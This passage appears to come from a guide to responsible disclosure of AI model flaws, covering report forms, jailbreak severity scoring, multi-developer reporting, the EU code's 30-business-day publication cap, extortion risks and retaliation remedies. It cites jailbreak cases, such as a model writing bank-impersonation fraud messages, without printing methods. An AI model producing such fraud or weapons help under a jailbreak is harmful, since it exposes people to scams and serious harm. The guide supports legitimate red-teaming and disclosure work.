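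The researcher's report on the fraud prompts, using the form's main fields, could look like this:

| Field | Her entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model and version, reached through the API from the Netherlands, with dates |
| What happened | The model wrote messages impersonating a bank in 12 of 200 attempts |
| What should have happened | A refusal, since the developer's usage policy bans fraud |
| Evidence | Results for each prompt, the 95% range, her scoring rule and the request numbers |
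| Steps to reproduce | The prompts and settings, with a suggested number of attempts for each |
| Severity for one person | Loss of savings |
| Severity for society | Higher, if criminals automate the messages |
| Already reported to | Other affected developers, on the same day |
| Publication | Planned date under the developer's procedure |

The form asks about individuals and society separately because some flaws look minor in one conversation but do serious damage across millions. It also asks about a "potential" policy violation, because people consulted on the design thought the earlier wording, "policy violations", might imply that the reporter had done something wrong. In her own account, the reporter should likewise describe what the model did, without calling her prompts a breach of the terms.

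For jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, Anthropic has published a draft severity scale that scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily other people could get hold of the method.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers usually grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria and have an interest in grading them low. If the researcher explains her own grade, another expert can check it later. On the last item of Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps the method confidential and gets the full score if the method is public, so publishing the method can raise the jailbreak's severity rating.

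The researcher should keep an exact copy of what she sent, the date, and the records that support it. The report should leave out other people's personal data and any dangerous model answers the developer doesn't need. If she wants to send the report herself, she can still use FLARE-AI's form to generate and download it without storing it on the project's server.

### When several models share the flaw

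A jailbreak that works on one company's model will often work on another's. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting such a flaw to a dozen organisations could mean filling in forms for a day or more. Many researchers will stop after the first report, and the company that receives it has little reason to pass it on to competitors.

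FLARE-AI lets a researcher send one report to many recipients. When she names the affected models, the software suggests their developers, along with suitable security agencies and public databases of AI incidents, and she chooses which to send it to. At its launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them, so a researcher will probably have to contact most developers herself.

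She can also ask an established coordinator for help. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled software flaws that affect several companies. It has begun to take on AI models too. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered two methods that worked on a number of AI services. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body dedicated to AI, which would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer at once and let the researcher publish after a limited delay.

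Confidentiality rules complicate reports to several companies. Anthropic promises not to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but it also asks them not to reveal a flaw in its own systems to any third party without its written agreement. A researcher can comply and still warn every company by testing each model separately and giving each developer only the results for its own. She should send all the reports on the same day, so that one company's fix doesn't alert attackers before the others know of the problem.

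Reporting a finding is harder under a private bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether the confidentiality agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic allow a participant to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on that developer's model. Anyone who expects a method to work on several developers' models should get written permission for such reports before signing.

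### The line between a deadline and a threat

In Samwald and colleagues' wording, the fourth condition of Measure 3.5 bars evaluators from using what they find "to threaten Signatories, users, or other actors in the value chain". The value chain includes companies that build products on the model, so threatening to publish flaws in a bank's chatbot unless the bank pays would also break the condition. According to the text, disclosure under "pre-agreed policies and timelines" does not count as coercion.

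This exception is essential, because every publication date puts some pressure on a developer. It probably covers a date set under the developer's public procedure, even if the two sides never negotiated one. The fifth condition requires evaluators to follow that procedure, and it would make no sense for the fourth to punish them for doing so. A careful researcher can remove any doubt by accepting the procedure in her first message:

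> I attach a full report on a flaw in your model. I accept your disclosure procedure and plan to publish on March 22, after the delay it allows. Please tell me before then if you think publication would increase the risk.

This message is on the safe side of the line. She has handed over everything she knows, asks for nothing in return, and will publish whether or not the developer is pleased with her. Now suppose she writes this instead:

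> I have found a way to make your model write convincing bank fraud. For $20,000, I will keep the details to myself.

This is a threat, although she never mentions publication. The company can only understand her offer of silence as a warning that she will publish if it doesn't pay. She would lose the code's protection and, in many countries, risk prosecution for blackmail.

On payment, HackerOne's AI safe harbour statement goes further than the EU code. It gives "withholding findings unless payment is provided" as an example of conduct that may not be good faith. That would include a researcher who offers to sell her report and promises to tell nobody if the company declines. Her offer is arguably not a threat under the fourth condition, since the company is no worse off if it refuses. But Anthropic forbids researchers to make payment a condition of disclosure, and both Anthropic and OpenAI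 have required reports to be unconditional.

The third message contains no request for money:

> Unless you introduce identity checks for all API customers by March 22, I will publish my results.

People could reasonably disagree about this case. In the researcher's defence, she gains nothing personally, the change might protect the public, and she may be entitled to publish on March 22 anyway. The code's purpose also supports a reading that lets researchers press for safety improvements.

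The developer would reply that this is still a threat, whatever the researcher wants, because she is using her findings to dictate a business decision that affects every customer, most of whom have nothing to do with the flaw. The exception doesn't clearly help her either, because it protects disclosure on an agreed timeline but doesn't mention offers to cancel the disclosure.

That offer is the real problem with the message. If the company gave in, she would keep quiet, and the public would never learn about the flaw. The message therefore probably breaks the condition, and certainly does so if she threatens to publish before the procedure allows. She can avoid the risk by separating the date from the demand:

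> I plan to publish on March 22. I recommend identity checks for all API customers, and my article will note any changes you make by then.

The researcher will publish whether or not the company agrees to fix the problem. The company still has a reason to fix it, since it would prefer the published account to say that it had.

### Bounties, consulting and campaigns

A researcher may want a reward, a contract or a change in the law and still report a flaw honestly. Such a motive doesn't break the fourth condition, which is about how she uses her findings. Company rules can be stricter. Anthropic presumes good faith only if researchers test for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to the company. Read literally, this excludes anyone who also hopes to publish a paper.

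A researcher should write a short, dated note of her interests before she contacts the developer, listing any bounty she plans to claim, any business she has with the developer or its competitors, and any campaign she supports. She should then log every conversation about money or policy, including phone calls, and record who raised the subject and what each side said. If the developer later accuses her of extortion, the log can show that she sent the full report before anyone mentioned payment.

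Someone seeking a bounty should submit the complete report first and then claim the reward listed in the company's published table. HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that "I found this bug, and I want $10,000 for it" can come across as blackmail, because it suggests that something will happen if the company pays less. HackerOne's *Misconduct* page also counts it as extortion to hint at further flaws and withhold them until a reward arrives. A researcher who thinks the reward is too low can ask the platform to mediate.

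A consultant who reports a finding should leave her rates and services out of the report, and preferably wait until the case is closed to offer them. If the company asks for paid help first, she should keep that email and reply in a separate thread. She should also check that any contract doesn't restrict publication of what she has already found. Her article should mention any payment, which may also mean she no longer counts as independent under the EU code.

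A campaigner can criticise the company as loudly as before, and can use her findings in her campaign once she has published them. Until then, she should keep her campaign demands out of her correspondence about the flaw. If she thinks a regulator ought to know, she should check any confidentiality terms and then report the matter, rather than tell the company that she might.

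## How long a developer may delay publication

A developer that can postpone publication indefinitely can suppress a finding without suing anyone or closing an account. The fifth condition of Measure 3.5 therefore limits the delay. Evaluators must follow the developer's public disclosure procedure, but that procedure must state that the developer "cannot delay or block publication", as Samwald and colleagues word it, for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The developer can insist on a longer delay only if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

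A developer can delay publication for at most thirty business days, and can choose a shorter delay or none. Once the delay ends, an evaluator can publish even if the developer objects, hasn't replied or hasn't fixed the flaw.

### Counting the days

The period of delay starts on the day someone makes the developer "aware of the findings", which should be the day the report arrives through the developer's published channel. The developer can't postpone the start until it has opened the email, reproduced the flaw or prepared a fix, because the measure includes none of these conditions.

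The evaluator's report has to contain the findings. An email that only promises details gives the developer nothing to act on and probably doesn't start the 30-business-day period. If the evaluator later reports a new attack, the developer can fairly claim another 30 business days for that attack, but the evaluator's answers to questions about the original report shouldn't restart the period.

The chapter's glossary doesn't define a business day. The nearest model, and a sensible guide, is the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), which sets general rules for counting time limits in EU law. It counts every day as a working day except Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. A period starts the day after the event that triggers it and runs to the end of its last day. The regulation covers acts of the Council and the Commission, so it probably doesn't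 govern a company's disclosure procedure under the code of practice, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) calls a voluntary tool.

If a developer receives a report on Monday, September 7, 2026, day one is September 8. If no public holidays fall in that period, the thirtieth business day is Monday, October 19, and the evaluator can publish on October 20.

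However, September 7 and October 12 were federal holidays in the United States. An American developer could exclude October 12, which would move the last day to October 20. If it also argued that nobody was at work to receive the report on September 7, the last day would be October 21. The EU regulation doesn't settle this, because it refers to holidays in member states and EU institutions. An evaluator can avoid the argument by waiting two more days, until October 22. Developers could prevent it by naming the country whose holidays count, or by promising 42 calendar days instead.

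### Who decides on a longer delay

The measure says that a longer timeline for publication must be exceptionally necessary, but it doesn't say who decides whether it is. By contrast, the same chapter lets a developer submit its safety report late only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The test for publication doesn't refer to anyone's judgment, so it is objective, and a developer's sincere belief that it needs more time is not enough.

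In practice the developer decides first, since it writes the procedure and controls the evaluator's account. The AI Office doesn't have to approve a delay in advance, but it can review the decision afterwards. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions they make in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and show them to the office on request. Holding back a finding because of systemic risk is surely one of those decisions. The evaluator, however, has no formal way to appeal the delay.

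Under this wording, publication itself must materially increase the risk, so embarrassment or an approaching product launch would not qualify. "Exceptionally" rules out a policy of holding back every jailbreak for 90 days, and "timeline" implies that the delay has an end. But "such as" leaves room for other reasons, for example a flaw that several developers need time to fix, and the measure sets no maximum for the extension.

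If a developer asks for more time, the evaluator should ask for the reason in writing, a new date, and a list of the details the developer considers dangerous. If the reason seems weak, she can take it to the AI Office before she publishes. If she publishes a weapons jailbreak over the developer's objection, she could lose her protection even if she later turns out to be right.

### When the procedure is missing or has no cap

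A developer without a public disclosure procedure might argue that evaluators can't meet the condition of following one and so have no protection. This would let the developer benefit from breaking its own commitment. The better reading is that, with no procedure to follow, evaluators only need to meet the other four conditions. They should still give the developer 30 business days' notice, because a proper procedure could not normally have required more.

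A company is more likely to have a procedure that leaves out the cap. The condition describes a procedure that "will specify at least" the 30-day limit, so an evaluator can argue that a rule requiring the company's permission binds her for only 30 business days. This argument works only for the code's promise, because a company's own safe harbour usually depends on following its policy in full. If she publishes on business day 31 without permission, she may keep her protection under the code but lose the company's separate promise not to sue. She should therefore ask the developer, before she starts testing, to confirm in writing that the cap overrides its usual rules.

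### How the cap compares with other deadlines

Software security has had publication deadlines for years. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. That is only three days longer than the code's six weeks.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has a *90+30 policy* that gives a company 90 days to release a patch. If the company meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. A company that will miss the deadline by no more than 14 days can ask for a grace period, in which case the team publishes the details on day 120.

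The table shows how these deadlines, and the terms of four signatories of the code, apply to a report received on September 7, 2026. The OpenAI and Google terms may have changed since the dates shown.

| Rules | Fixed limit? | Does the researcher need permission? | Does the clock run from the fix? | When she could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | 30 business days, with an exception | Not after the limit | No | After October 19, before public holidays |
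| CERT/CC | 45 days, adjustable | No | No | October 22 |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days without a patch | No | Yes, if the patch comes in time | December 6 without a patch; January 5, 2027, at the latest with one |
| OpenAI, July 2024 | No, but it aims to decide within 90 days | Yes | No | December 6 if OpenAI meets its target |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | No | Yes, in writing | No | No date |
| Google, February 2025 | No, only "reasonable advance notice" | No | No | No date |
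| IBM, February 2025 | No, IBM defines a "reasonable" time | Not expressly | Yes, IBM recommends waiting 30 days after the fix | No date until there is a fix |

December 6 is a Sunday. Google moves its own deadlines to the next working day when they fall on a weekend or a US public holiday, so under that rule the publication date would be December 7.

### Do signatories' policies meet the cap?

None of the four companies includes the code's cap in these terms. OpenAI's 90-day target is more than twice the cap, and a target doesn't entitle a researcher to publish. OpenAI's March 2026 announcement of its safety bounty set no timetable, and neither did its disclosure page as of June.

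Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But its rules ask researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have Anthropic's written confirmation. If Anthropic were slow to reply, it could block publication without refusing permission. IBM's rules have a similar weakness, since its recommended 30-day wait begins only when a fix is public, and some flaws are never fixed.

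Google asks researchers for "reasonable" notice before they publish and doesn't require permission, but reasonable notice could mean more than six weeks. The only period Google specifies is the 90 days it gives other companies, and it says it "expects to be held to the same standard".

Three of the four sets of terms are older than the code, which may explain why they don't mention the cap. The fourth, Anthropic's bounty rules, was published ten months after the code. Anthropic could reply that these rules cover software flaws and exclude jailbreaks, but it would then need another public procedure for evaluators' findings about its models, and none is known. A private access agreement could give evaluators the right to publish after 30 business days, but it would not meet the requirement for a public procedure.

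On their published terms, none of the four meets the cap. The AI Office could raise this with them, although its powers don't yet cover every model. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the office can enforce the Act's rules for new models from 2026 and for existing ones from 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic give themselves more freedom when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no strict timetable either, and OpenAI normally waits for the other company's consent. But it may publish without consent if the company doesn't respond or isn't diligent about fixing the flaw, or if the public interest makes disclosure essential. Researchers who report flaws to OpenAI have no such list of exceptions.

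Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is a separate policy for flaws that its Claude models discover. Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or after a patch, according to a passage quoted by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck also complained that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90 days had passed. A researcher who reports a flaw to Anthropic could reasonably ask for a deadline too.

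A signatory could meet the cap with a short clause:

> You may publish your findings 30 business days after we receive them, whether or not we have replied, agreed or fixed the flaw. We start counting on the day after we receive them and leave out weekends and Irish public holidays. If we believe publication would materially increase a systemic risk, we will explain why in writing, list the details you should hold back, and give you a date for publishing them.

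### Is six weeks too short or too long?

Delaying publication protects the public by giving a developer time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. That reason does not apply to some findings about AI models. If a model rates women's job applications lower than men's, the developer will not have a fix ready in six weeks, and attackers have no use for the details. Employers could stop using the model as soon as they learned of the bias, so a long delay only prolongs its use.

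Models also go out of date quickly. The code requires developers to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless they are about to release a better one. If a developer replaces a model after six months, a 90-day delay takes up half of the model's time on the market, while a delay at the code's cap takes up less than a quarter. When a paper appears late, the developer can answer that the problem concerns an old version. Nasr and colleagues waited 90 days to publish their extraction of ChatGPT's training data in 2023. Under the code's cap, they could have published almost seven weeks earlier.

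Developers of hosted models can also get a fix to users faster than most software companies can. Willis (2025), announcing a change to Project Zero's policy, explained that a fix can take a long time to reach people's devices because other companies first have to build it into their products and users then have to install it. The developer of a hosted model can change the version on its own servers, and most customers get the fix at once, so the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows after a patch are unnecessary. The developer of a downloadable model can't repair the copies people already have, so no delay in publication would make those copies safe.

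The best evidence for a longer delay is how long companies take to fix ordinary software. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the team's reports with their dates. Microsoft received one about Windows on October 5, 2026, and released a fix eight days later. Samsung received one about its audio software on August 3, and the flaw was still on the overdue list on November 3, two days after the 90-day deadline. Two flaws in Google's own Pixel phones were on the same list 231 days after being reported on March 17.

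By November 3, companies had closed 57 of the team's reports from 2026, and another 23 had been open for more than six weeks. Only 29 of these 80 reports, or 36%, were closed within six weeks. If AI developers took as long, most flaws would become public under a six-week deadline before a fix was ready. But these are software flaws, and there is no known comparable record for AI models. The Pixel cases also show that a longer deadline doesn't guarantee a fix.

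CERT/CC regards 45 days as a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It allows more time for flaws that require hard changes, such as rewriting a technical standard. A jailbreak that a developer can stop only by retraining the model may also justify more time.

Software practice and the code differ most over dangerous flaws. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if a threat is especially serious, and Project Zero cuts its deadline to seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. The code instead allows a longer delay when disclosure would be dangerous. Both approaches make sense, because people who learn of a serious software flaw can switch off the affected service, but knowing about a jailbreak that might help someone plan a biological attack wouldn't help them protect themselves from the attack.

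The code has no provision for publishing early when attackers already know the method. CERT/CC may publish early if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw, or the company doesn't respond or denies that the flaw exists. An evaluator in one of these situations should ask the developer to agree to an earlier date. A developer that denies the flaw has little reason to refuse, because it isn't using the time to prepare a fix.

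Flaws shared by several developers also justify a longer delay. Each signatory's 30 business days run from its own notice. If an evaluator reports a shared flaw to one company on September 7 and to a second on October 5, she may publish about the first after October 19 and about the second after November 16. Publishing the method on October 20 would expose the second company's model 15 days after she notified that company. She can avoid this by reporting to all the affected companies on the same day. If she discovers the overlap late, she should hold back the method until the later date.

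AI tools may make all of these deadlines harder to meet. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find and report 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for only 629, or 12%. Maintainers who receive reports faster than they can fix the flaws need more time. But attackers can use AI tools to find the same flaws, so a long delay may not keep the flaws secret. Large AI developers have far more staff than a typical open-source project, so it is harder for them to justify a delay by saying they have too many reports to handle.

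Six weeks is a reasonable default delay for publishing findings about AI models. Most findings don't need longer, and the dangerous ones qualify for the exception. Applying the exception to a whole study would often be excessive, because usually only the method could help an attacker.

### Publishing part of a finding

Since July 29, 2025, Project Zero has tried announcing some information within about a week of each report: the company that received it, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end. It withholds the technical details until the deadline. Willis hoped this would alert companies that build on the affected product and encourage them to ask for the fix. He accepted that some companies would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix, but called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The security expert Bruce Schneier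 expressed mixed feelings about the idea in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

For AI models, an evaluator can publish much more than this, including failure rates, without helping an attacker. A developer would struggle to argue that "the model helped with 12 of 200 requests for fraud" materially increases a systemic risk. Naming the technique would be riskier, because other people could try variations until one worked.

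Suppose she reports a jailbreak for biological weapons advice to two developers on September 7, and both ask for more time. She could publish in stages:

| Date | What she publishes |
|---|---|
| October 22 | The models, the kind of harm, the failure rates, the date of her report and each company's response |
| December 7, if both companies have fixed the flaw | A general description of the method |
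| Never | The working prompts and the models' dangerous answers |

If one company still has no fix on December 7, the researcher could withhold the description for longer but announce that the flaw remains. This keeps some pressure on the company without revealing the method.

The first stage has to wait until the cap on delay expires, unless the developers agree to an earlier notice. Even a short announcement counts as publication, and a rule like Anthropic's forbids revealing that a flaw exists. Developers could allow early notices in their procedures, which would give them less control over publicity but let their customers know that a problem was under investigation.

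Partial publication makes a result harder to check. The evaluator can publish a hash of the full report to show that she hasn't changed her account, since the hash would no longer match if she altered a word. The hash proves that the report existed, but she would still need a second laboratory to confirm its results.

### Conference deadlines

A researcher who wants to present a finding at a conference should work out when to report it by counting back from the day the paper becomes public. If that day is December 1, 2026, she has to report the flaw by October 19. An American developer might not count the holidays on November 11 and 26, in which case the latest safe date is October 15. She also needs to find out when the conference releases titles and abstracts, since either could reveal the flaw weeks before her talk.

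A researcher may need to act sooner if outside reviewers will read her paper. Sending it to them in confidence probably isn't publication under the code, but it could break a company policy that forbids disclosure to third parties. She can ask the developer for permission to share the paper, submit a version without the method, or report the flaw early enough for the delay to end before she submits. If she has signed a bounty's confidentiality agreement, she also needs to check its terms.

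A planned conference talk is not a reason for a researcher to delay reporting a flaw to the developer. If she discovers a serious flaw in June and reports it in October, users are exposed to it for four extra months. Reporting in June gives the developer more time to address it and still leaves her free to speak in December. The developer can't treat her talk as a reason for a longer delay, because presenting a finding at a conference is no more dangerous than publishing it on a website. If the developer raises a serious objection shortly before the talk, she can present the failure rates and keep the method for a later paper.

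## When a developer retaliates anyway

A researcher can meet every condition, including the publication delay, and the developer may still close her account on the day her article appears. It might instead send her a letter from its lawyers or cancel a planned joint project. Her options depend on whether she can show why the developer acted and whether anyone can enforce its promise.

### Proving why the developer acted

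Measure 3.5 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* rules out retaliation "as a consequence of their testing and/or publication of findings". An evaluator who complains therefore has to prove that the developer acted against her and that it did so because of her testing or publication. A suspension email proves the action, but the reason is harder to prove because most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

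At first, timing is often the researcher's best evidence of retaliation. Suppose the researcher from the fraud study has used her account for 70 days and loses it the day after she publishes. A suspension at a random time in that period would have had about a 1.4% chance of falling on that day, so coincidence is unlikely. But the developer can answer that its staff read the article, looked at her account and found 5,000 requests for help with fraud. That leaves doubt about whether it suspended her for publishing or for the requests, as there was with the Midjourney bans.

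Under the code, that answer shouldn't succeed. If the forbidden requests were the test, the developer closed her account because of the test, even if nobody meant to punish her. Most tests of a model's safeguards break the usage policy, so the promise would protect almost nobody if routine enforcement didn't count as "retaliation", as the developer could argue.

The developer's defence that the researcher violated its terms of service is much stronger if she is relying on a company policy that doesn't waive those terms. She then has to show that the violation was a pretext for retaliation, and the records described below would help.

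| What she needs to show | Useful records | The developer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| It knew about the research | Her emailed plan, her report and any acknowledgement | The team that closed the account never saw them |
| It acted because she published | The dated article, the suspension notice and the time of her last successful request | The article revealed a real violation |
| It had tolerated the same requests | Her request log, with any earlier warnings | Nobody had noticed them |
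| It treated other people differently | Logs from colleagues who sent the same prompts and published nothing | They sent fewer requests |
| Its explanation changed | Every message from its staff, with dates | The first reply was automated |

A researcher should download her usage records before she publishes, since a ban could lock her out of her account. Colleagues' logs are most useful if they were made before the ban, because asking colleagues to repeat the prompts afterwards would put their accounts at risk too.

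She can also get some of the developer's records under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply. Her request should cover flags on her account, staff notes about her and the recorded reason for the suspension. The developer can hold back trade secrets and other people's data, and records about a university's shared account may not all count as hers. But such requests can work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected them, including the closure of their accounts.

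### Appealing to the company and the platform

An internal appeal is the cheapest way to get an account back, and it can also produce evidence. The researcher should ask which rule she broke, which requests broke it, whether a person made the decision, and whether that person knew about her study. She should ask the company to preserve its records and set a date for a reply. She should also copy in the team that received her report, because the support staff who handle appeals may not know about it.

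She should not open a new account while she waits, because that would give the company another reason to ban her and possibly a legal claim against her. In 2016 the US appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that a firm broke computer-misuse law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

A researcher who receives a lawyer's letter should note its deadline, stop the disputed activity, keep every record, and pass the letter to her university's lawyers or her own before replying. Independent researchers can ask organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation for help.

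If the developer runs its disclosure programme through HackerOne, the researcher can also ask the platform to mediate, citing HackerOne's guidance on good faith. Once a programme has adopted the AI safe harbour, only HackerOne staff can switch it off, so the platform should be able to confirm what the developer had promised on the day of the test. HackerOne can't reopen an account on the developer's own service, though, and it makes each company responsible for its own programme rules.

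### Complaining to the EU AI Office

The AI Office has three reporting channels, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but none is meant for an outside tester who has lost her account. Evaluators who rely on Measure 3.5 will naturally think of the office because the measure's promise is in a voluntary code that the Commission oversees.

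| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Anyone | AI systems the office supervises, but not breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies whose AI systems use another firm's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a developer | Violations of the AI Act | Yes |

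The exclusion in the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* matters most, because the code's safety chapter is a way of complying with Article 55. The second channel covers Article 55, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify as downstream providers. A test script almost certainly doesn't make a researcher one. A company that sells a product built on the model would qualify, and it might want to complain if the developer had silenced someone who was finding flaws in the model.

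The whistleblower channel might be open to an evaluator with an access agreement, because it accepts contractors as well as employees, shareholders and managers (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). This protection would make retaliation much easier for her to prove, as the directive presumes it once a protected person shows that she made a report and then suffered harm. The company then has to prove that it had another reason for its actions.

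A contractor may struggle to qualify as an "independent external" evaluator, because the code requires such evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer. The directive also covers only information that people acquire through their work, so it probably doesn't protect a customer with an ordinary account.

A researcher who doesn't qualify for any of these channels can still write to the AI Office. Article 89 of the Act, reproduced on the *EU AI Act* page, lets the office monitor whether developers adhere to approved codes, and a well-documented letter could prompt it to ask questions. If the flaw is more urgent than the suspension, the researcher could also brief a member of the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel, unlike an individual, can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model under the European Commission's *Article 90*.

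#### What the office can do

No individual can require the European Commission to open a case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets the procedure for fines, provides only that the Commission "may" start proceedings. Before closing them, the Commission must hear a downstream provider whose complaint started the case, but it need not hear a researcher who sent a tip.

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to 3% of that turnover, or €300 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can impose a fine only if the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently, and it must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

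The best argument that closing an evaluator's account breaches the Act as well as the code is that Article 55 requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a developer that drives away its critics can't do this properly. One closed account would rarely be enough to prove that, but the case would be much stronger against a developer that removed every evaluator who published bad results.

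The Commission has no clear power to order the developer to restore an account either. It can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the provision that allows this, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, doesn't mention Article 55. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, it can also ask for steps to reduce a risk, but only after its own evaluation has raised serious concern. Emergency measures require an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and suspending an account seldom creates such a risk.

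Negotiation is more promising. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. It could use these talks, or less formal ones, to press for the evaluator's return. The Commission can make some commitments from a structured dialogue binding and reopen a closed case if the developer breaks them.

The Commission can also demand access for its own evaluations, including access to everything the developer's employees can use, and can require the developer to stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do. A suspended researcher could apply to be one of the outside experts who carry out these evaluations, but she would have to keep confidential information secret, and the developer could object that she wasn't independent.

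The developer may see evidence that researchers send to the Commission. If the Commission issues preliminary findings, it must give the developer the documents mentioned in them, with confidential details removed, and the developer's outside lawyers and experts may see more. Anyone who volunteers documents agrees to this by sending them. Researchers should therefore mark confidential passages and leave out the names of colleagues who helped in private.

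### Going to court

A published promise helps a researcher more when a developer sues her than when she wants to sue the developer. To bring a claim under the EU code, she would first have to show that the promise gives her any rights. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI Act gives individuals no dedicated claim for damages, although they might have one under other EU or national law.

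Many European legal systems let a contract benefit someone who didn't sign it. To use that rule, an evaluator would have to persuade a court that a developer's signature on a voluntary code creates a contract with the Commission, and that both parties meant her to be able to enforce it. She would be much better off with an access agreement that repeats the code's promise word for word, because she could then sue for ordinary breach of contract.

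Consumer law offers another argument. In the EU, a company may be illegally misleading consumers if it advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm commitment in it. But the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy, and few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer treats evaluators.

#### Using a company's policy as a defence

If the developer sues, its own policy can help the researcher defend herself. A company that has declared testing authorised, as Microsoft and Meta do for security research, can hardly claim that the same testing was unauthorised access. The policy can also waive the contract term she broke, which gives her a defence to a claim for breach of contract.

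Relying on a policy can help a researcher even when it contains neither. Many courts will not let a company break a clear promise if someone reasonably acted on it and would suffer if it were broken. A researcher could use this argument against Anthropic, which promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy but doesn't waive its terms. She should be able to show that she read the policy before testing, which is another reason to save a dated copy. In England this argument generally works only as a defence, while most American states also allow people to sue on it.

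A company's right to change its policy weakens all three defences, but mostly for tests done after the change. Suppose a researcher tests a model in March, the company withdraws its safe harbour in April, and she repeats the test in May. Her March test should remain authorised because she had permission at the time. The May test has no such protection if she knew of the change. If nobody had told her, she could cite a 2007 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that new terms posted on a phone company's website did not bind a customer who had received no notice of them.

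A company's right to change its safe harbour policy matters more when a researcher claims to have relied on it, because the company can argue that nobody could reasonably count on a promise it had openly reserved the right to withdraw. A policy that lets the company alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith causes a similar problem, although courts often require companies to use such discretion honestly.

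Laws against SLAPPs, lawsuits that aim to silence public criticism, may protect a researcher better than any company promise. California lets defendants ask a court to throw out such claims early and order the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. EU countries had until May 7, 2026, to put a similar directive into national law for cases with a cross-border element. The directive also lets courts refuse to enforce abusive judgments from outside the EU, which matters to European researchers because most large developers are American. These researchers may need to check whether their country has passed the necessary law.

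### Would the five conditions have helped?

No AI developer is publicly known to have sued an outside researcher for testing its model. The closest precedents come from social media platforms, which have suspended or sued people who studied them.

#### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. On October 16, 2020, Facebook told the researchers to shut the extension down by November 30 or face further enforcement. They refused, and Facebook disabled their accounts on August 3, 2021. Edelson said Facebook did this within hours of her team telling the company that they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol.

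Facebook said the extension broke its ban on automated data collection and collected information about people without their consent. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were public. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Facebook also cited a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, until a commission official wrote that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The dispute never reached court. The suspensions also cut off the team's other research on the platform.

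Edelson and McCoy would probably have met the first four conditions of a promise like Measure 3.5. They didn't disrupt the service, endanger the public or threaten anyone, and Mozilla's review would have helped them on user data. The fifth condition would have hindered their work. If they had reported a finding on the day the letter arrived, a 30-business-day delay would have ended in late November, after the presidential election on November 3.

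#### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, on July 31, 2023. The group had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform, and X blamed the group for the loss of tens of millions of dollars in advertising. X alleged that the group had broken the platform's terms by collecting posts automatically, and had used someone else's login to get data from Brandwatch, a firm that analyses social media. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

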